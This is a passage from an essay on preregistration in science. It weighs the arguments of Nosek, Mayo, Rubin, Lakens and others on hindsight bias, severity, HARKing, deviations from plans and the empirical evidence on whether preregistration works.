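In 2018 the psychologist Brian Nosek and his colleagues defended preregistration as a way to separate prediction from "postdiction", their word for explaining results after seeing them. People who confuse the two become overconfident in their explanations. Hindsight bias makes the two easy to confuse, because once people know how something turned out, they tend to feel that they expected it. Researchers who write down their predictions first can check their memories against the record. Nosek and his colleagues also argued that someone who runs one test, chosen in advance, on new data can rely on its stated 5% error rate.

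Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism* (2024), thinks that some defences of preregistration come close to Giere's view that evidence used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, which few philosophers accept. Choi recommends weak predictivism instead, and finds registration useful on several versions of it. On Maher's version, we trust a prediction because of the track record of the method that produced it, and a registry preserves the failures that journals leave out of that record. Lange distrusts claims that merely string unrelated facts together, and registration can help expose them. For example, if researchers registered 35 coin tosses but report only 20, which alternate perfectly between heads and tails, the pattern probably came from leaving out the other 15.

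Worrall wants to know whether scientists needed the data to fix some part of a theory. He thinks that in a mature science anyone can tell this from the theory itself. Choi doubts that this works in other sciences, and borrows an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. A researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it is about healthcare or the military. If the effect appears only in men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only in women, that women are more sensitive to context. When either result is this easy to explain, the date a hypothesis was registered is a better guide than its theoretical rationale to whether the researcher needed the data to choose it.

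All these arguments rely on registration as a sign of something else, so they face the usual objection that signs can mislead. Rubin worries that a registered guess that happens to come true will get credit that only a good theory deserves. If the planner picked green on a whim, registering the choice does not give the planner a better reason for it.

There is now some evidence on the psychological part of Nosek's case. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) asked people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed. If preregistration protects researchers from hindsight bias, those who had preregistered should have found their results less expected. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a correlation of −0.01 between preregistration and expectedness among 351 presenters. With that many people,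 the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.09, so any relation in this group is probably weak.

The presenters decided whether to preregister, and those who did may have been studying more predictable things. A rating made afterwards also doesn't show what somebody expected beforehand. Even so, people had assumed that preregistration had a protective effect, and the first direct test did not find one. The result matters much less to anyone who wants preregistration for the reader's sake, because without it readers would not know that green was an afterthought, even if the searcher remembered.

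### Letting others judge the test

The psychologist Daniel Lakens holds that the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how capable a test was of showing a prediction to be false. He and his colleagues define it as a complete description of the planned analyses, "demonstrably created without access to the data". A private notebook would not qualify, even if its owner were honest, because nobody else could rely on its dates.

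Choi finds Lakens's account incomplete. It describes a social function of preregistration, but a social function may have nothing to do with knowledge, as when peer review rations space in journals. Choi suggests borrowing from the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that an observation counts as scientific only if the observer is open to correction by others.

Mayo answers more directly in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, which she posted in August 2026. She agrees with Lakens and adds that, besides a definition of severity, scientists need institutions through which they can check one another's claims. She has begun to call her approach "a kind of anti-deceit epistemology". But she warns against concluding that the case for preregistration is only social. For an error statistician, readers need to know about a search because it is part of what they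 are assessing.

Mayo therefore values preregistration as a means to severe testing. If a search doesn't make the test less severe, as can happen when searching a DNA database, she has no objection to a hypothesis that nobody registered. So the logical part of her case gives people who reject error probabilities no reason to preregister. She sees a tension between the popularity of preregistration and that of Bayesian methods, under which a researcher who planned a hypothesis and one who found it by searching can have the same evidence.

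The tension is smaller than she suggests. Wagenmakers, the Bayesian who thinks optional stopping is harmless, is also a prominent supporter of preregistration. Hardwicke and Wagenmakers (2023), in *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration*, argue that preregistration encourages researchers to make decisions without regard to the outcome and helps others decide how confident to be. A Bayesian can accept both points. Learning that a researcher ran a second, failed study of green jelly beans cuts the likelihood ratio from 16 to 3.4, and a registry is one of the few places where a reader could find that out. Rubin suggests that Bayesians may not need preregistration if researchers state their priors openly, but stating a prior does not reveal an unreported study.

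### Popper's severity without a registration

Rubin agrees that a precise registration can help people assess severity in Mayo's sense. Suppose a researcher registers three tests at the 0.05 level and publishes only the one that came out significant. Readers who look up the plan can see that there were three tests. That makes the familywise error rate about 0.14, so readers can lower the published test's minimum severity from 0.95 to 0.86.

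But Lakens and his colleagues also claim Popper's support, and Rubin thinks this is a mistake. Popper's severity ratio and his two conditions for a sincere test do not depend on how a researcher arrived at the hypothesis or the evidence. Readers can apply them to a p-hacked result or a HARKed hypothesis, and would reach the same answers if they saw the original plan.

Popper once wrote that scientists must lay down "criteria of refutation" beforehand, which sounds like preregistration. Rubin replies that Popper regarded all such agreements as provisional and allowed scientists to revise them after seeing the data. Rubin is right, but people can criticise a revision only if they know the original criteria. Adler could explain any behaviour because he had never said what would count against his theory.

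Rubin also takes the statement of evidence as given. But Popper sometimes required that statement to cover all attempts to refute the hypothesis, and a registry may be the only way to find the attempts that a paper leaves out. So preregistration can help with severity in Popper's sense when the missing tests are of the same hypothesis. It helps less in the searcher's case, because the missing tests there were of other colours.

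Popper relied on public criticism to correct for bias, and according to Rubin, he did not consider even lying a fundamental problem for science. Honest scientists also say false things, and other people discover both lies and honest mistakes by testing the claims.

This is probably right in the long run, but a hidden search is the kind of fault critics are least able to find. They can spot a vague theory or a badly chosen control group by reading the paper, but not the 19 comparisons it leaves out. If a reviewer asks why anyone would test only green, the searcher can say it was a hunch.

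A follower of Popper could therefore support preregistration because it gives critics more to check, while agreeing with Rubin that it leaves the severity ratio for a given piece of evidence unchanged. Lakens and his colleagues come close to this position when they write that preregistration allows criticism of decisions about the analysis.

### A plan, not a prison

Rubin argues that preregistration, as most people practise it, does not help with Mayo's severity either. Its supporters often call it "a plan, not a prison", because researchers may depart from the plan for good reasons. Suppose a researcher plans to use Student's t-test, which assumes that the two groups have equal variances. She finds that the variances differ and switches to Welch's t-test, which doesn't need that assumption. She has done nothing wrong, and she hasn't looked at which test gives the smaller p-value.

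But Mayo's error probabilities describe how a procedure would perform on many samples, and unexpected events would differ from sample to sample. A machine might break down, or half the participants might misunderstand a question. Nobody can list all the tests the researcher would have used, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Rubin concludes that if she would have departed from her plan in other circumstances, the severity is unknown even if she followed it exactly this time. He quotes Mayo's own verdict on such cases, that severity is low "because we don't have a clue how to compute it".

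Mayo could answer that error rates should refer to the experiment the researcher actually ran, the one with Welch's test. Rubin argues that this doesn't solve the problem. If the researcher commits permanently to the new procedure, it will be unsuitable for some samples, which also reduces severity. If she doesn't, the list of possible tests is open-ended again. In his view, preregistration works as its proponents claim only where people can be confident that nothing unexpected will happen, such as in factory quality control.

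He collects figures to show that researchers do treat their registrations as adjustable.

| Field | Sample | Share with at least one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 98 studies | 59% |
| Psychology | 27 studies | 93% |
| Neuroscience | 92 articles | 84% |
| Exercise trials in cancer | 31 trials | 87% |
| Gambling research | 20 studies | 65% (undisclosed deviations only) |
| Mainly clinical trials | 1,113 trials | 41–75% (changed outcomes only) |

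In these figures, a slightly smaller sample counts the same as a completely different outcome measure, so they show how often plans change but not how much the changes matter.

Lakens thinks readers can judge this case by case. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) argues that departing from a plan can lower or raise a test's severity, and can make the conclusions more valid. Suppose the person scoring acne accidentally finds out who ate the jelly beans. Replacing those scores with a second scorer's would break the plan but improve the test. For harder cases, Lakens proposes that readers ask which other analyses would have been defensible and whether they give the same result. Rubin objects that this check considers only the present sample and ignores what the researcher would have done with other samples.

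Readers can be better off with a plan than without one, even though Rubin is right that the exact error rate is unknown. In his own example, a researcher switches between Student's and Welch's tests. If the groups are the same size, both tests give the same value of t, and Welch's threshold is never lower than Student's. She will therefore never reject a null hypothesis that Student's test would not have rejected. With 50 people in each group and normally distributed measurements, her error rate can't be more than about 0.053, whereas the formula for two independent tests would give 0.0975.

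Worse deviations are harder to bound, but a plan still limits them. Joseph Simmons and his colleagues, who ran the Beatles experiment, estimated by simulation that a handful of common choices, such as adding participants or dropping a condition, can raise the rate of false positives from 5% to over 60%. Suppose a researcher would stick to her plan in nine samples out of ten and take all these liberties in the tenth. If what makes her abandon the plan has nothing to do with the result, her overall rate is

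$$0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.60=0.105$$

which is bad, but much better than 60%. If she would abandon it three times in four, which is about the average rate of deviation in Rubin's figures, the rate would be about 46%. Most real deviations are surely milder than this. Still, the calculation shows that the value of a plan depends on how often and how freely researchers leave it, and Rubin's argument treats every adjustable plan as equally uninformative.

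Readers can also learn from the registration whether the researcher departed from her plan this time, unless only she knows why. *Multi-Stage Registration* describes a fictional researcher, Reggie, who recruits extra participants and removes some data before running any analysis. He reports both changes, but readers have to take his word for when he made them. The paper proposes registering each change as it happens, with the reason for it. This would not satisfy Rubin, because the registration still wouldn't list the changes Reggie would have made in other samples, but it would let readers rule out that he made these changes to get a better result.

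### Judging a hypothesis by its stated reasons

Preregistration also makes HARKing harder to hide, which is worth doing only if HARKing does harm. Kerr listed twelve possible harms in 1998. He feared that researchers would build theories on chance results and that readers would never hear about the ideas that had not worked. He objected that a hypothesis written to fit the data could not fail. He also thought HARKing was dishonest, gave researchers an excuse to use statistical tests they were not entitled to, and made other kinds of fudging seem acceptable.

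Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, answers all twelve. He mainly argues that readers can judge a hypothesis by the reasons given for it, without knowing when anybody thought of them. He imagines a researcher who has some students eat an apple every day for a week, measures various outcomes, and finds that their mood has improved. She then learns from the literature that vitamin C is supposed to improve mood and that apples contain a lot of it. She writes an introduction that derives the hypothesis from these two claims, as if she had started there.

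Readers will be wrong about the order of events. But they can still judge how plausible the vitamin C argument makes the hypothesis without the new result, and then use the result to raise or lower that estimate, so they count the result only once. Rubin says that an apple may have made Newton think of gravity, but that people could assess the theory on other grounds and then count the apple as further evidence for it.

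Kerr had considered and rejected this approach because he thought that people who know a result may be unable to reconstruct what they would have believed without it. Rubin replies that hindsight may distort a researcher's private beliefs, but that readers can inspect the published reasons and see whether they are weak.

This is a good answer to Kerr's claim that a HARKed hypothesis must be a poor one, but it is less convincing about reasons that the reader never sees. If the apples had made people's mood worse, the researcher might have found an equally plausible argument about sugar. Suppose a reader who knows only the vitamin C argument gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.3, but would give it 0.15 after hearing about sugar as well. A result with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the first figure to 0.87 and the second to 0.74. The reader who hasn't heard about sugar therefore ends up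 too confident, even though the vitamin C argument is as good as it looks. If the researcher had made her prediction beforehand, readers would at least know that she found the vitamin C argument more convincing than its rivals before the data gave her a reason to.

Rubin relies on reviewers and other readers to supply the missing arguments, since scientists look for the best explanation, not just any explanation. A reader who knows as much about nutrition as the researcher can supply them, and then learns little more from knowing when the hypothesis was formed. Most readers know less, which is why Mohseni's analysis of HARKing depends on whether specialists choose better hypotheses than a search would find.

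The researcher in Rubin's example also searched through the data, measuring "a variety of different outcome variables" before settling on mood. Rubin treats this as separate from HARKing, and in principle it is, because someone can HARK and still disclose every test. In practice, HARKing and undisclosed testing seem to go together. To check Kerr's suspicion that HARKing encourages other fudging, Rubin analysed a survey of 217 German psychologists, all doctoral candidates or postdocs. HARKing had almost no correlation with falsifying data (−0.06) or with misreporting a p-value of 0.054 as below 0.05 (0.05). It did correlate with leaving out outcome measures (0.35), reporting only the studies that "worked" (0.28), and deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how that would affect the results (0.26).

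Rubin finds little support for a slippery slope and points out that all three practices can be legitimate. But the same practices also hide a search. Someone who learns that a paper was HARKed has some reason to suspect that it leaves out results, even if the HARKing itself did no harm.

Rubin is right, in reply to Kerr's Popperian objection, that whether a hypothesis is falsifiable depends on its content. "All swans are white" is falsifiable even if somebody thought of it after seeing only white swans. Kerr's better point was that the data could not have counted against a hypothesis written to fit them, however falsifiable it is. Mayo and Worrall disagree about whether that matters.

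Rubin also defends one-sided tests whose direction the researcher chose after seeing the data, if theory supports that direction. But a researcher who can find theory for either direction, and always tests at 0.05 in the direction of the data, will get a false positive 10% of the time. Rubin would say that each reported test still has a rate of 5%, so this part of the dispute over HARKing is the same as the dispute over error rates.

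### What has changed in practice

The most striking evidence comes from registered reports. Anne Scheel and her colleagues compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary psychology papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. If π is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, and researchers report every test, the expected share of positive results is

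$$\text{power}\times\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)$$

For this to reach 96%, at least about 96% of the hypotheses would have to be true, and the power would have to be at least 96%. Choi notes that neither is believable, so there must be some selection in ordinary papers.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to preregistration. Registered reports combine a fixed plan with a promise to publish, and they may also test riskier hypotheses, since the format encourages researchers to repeat earlier studies. A count of positive results also can't decide between Mayo and Rubin, since Rubin doesn't deny that researchers select their results.

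Preregistration without the promise to publish has a weaker record. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. They expected preregistration to reduce p-hacking, and so to lead to fewer significant results and smaller effects, but found no clear difference in either. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging about 960 participants, compared with 537. Larger samples detect more real effects, which may have hidden a fall in false positives, and the confidence interval for the difference in significant results was wide. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of preregistration than against any effect at all.

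In economics, the level of detail in the analysis plan seems to matter. Maziarz cites an analysis of 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments, in which Abel Brodeur and his colleagues concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can reduce both p-hacking and publication bias. Another study claimed that preregistration and similar reforms had produced highly replicable findings. Critics pointed out that it had no control group and that its authors had not preregistered their main claim about preregistration, and the journal retracted it.

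Preregistration also doesn't stop researchers from leaving planned hypotheses out of their reports. According to Maziarz, a 2023 study led by van den Akker found that this happened in about half of preregistered psychology experiments. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations, says that preregistration can still be valuable when researchers document their changes to the plan, but that psychologists either don't report most changes or report them unsystematically.

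In these cases the plan is public and anyone could compare it with the paper, but few people do. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a 2013 survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. They built a tool that uses a language model to compare a registration with the finished paper. It shows the passages behind each judgement so a human reader can check it.

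This neglect is a bigger problem for some defences of preregistration than for others. A plan that nobody reads may still discipline the researcher who wrote it, as Nosek hoped. But it can't help others judge severity, which is what Lakens and Mayo want from it, or help critics of the kind Popper relied on.

### Registering for novelty

Many published findings do not hold up when other people repeat the studies, a problem known as the replication crisis. Maziarz argues that preregistration would not end it even if every plan covered every decision and every researcher followed their plan. Researchers would still need publications, and journals would still prefer surprising ones. Results also often depend on small choices. Maziarz cites a study that found nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a single kind of brain-imaging experiment, with results that varied substantially between them.

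A researcher who knows the field can therefore guess which design will give a publishable result, and register that one. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". A drug company, for example, might enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. It might also use a sugar pill as the placebo instead of one that mimics the drug's side effects, which makes it easier for patients to guess which group they are in. Once a positive result is published, the most publishable finding may be that the effect is absent or reversed, so the next team has a reason to register a design that will contradict it. Even if each team behaves impeccably, the field still ends up with many careful studies that disagree.

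Choosing a favourable design in advance is a different fault from searching for a result. If a treatment does nothing and the study is sound, choosing the design in advance leaves the chance of a false positive at 5%, whatever the researcher hoped for. Mayo and Rubin would both accept that. If the treatment does help the chosen patients, the result is true of them, and the mistake is to apply it to everybody else. Critics can see who took part and which placebo they received, so public criticism is more likely to catch this fault than a hidden search.

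The problem is harder across a whole field. Maziarz points out that if 20 teams register the same experiment on a treatment that does nothing, we should expect one of them to get a significant result by chance. With a complete registry, readers can at least count the other 19. But if each team has registered a slightly different experiment in the hope of finding something new, the count is harder to interpret, because a lone positive result may be a fluke or may come from the one design able to detect a real effect.
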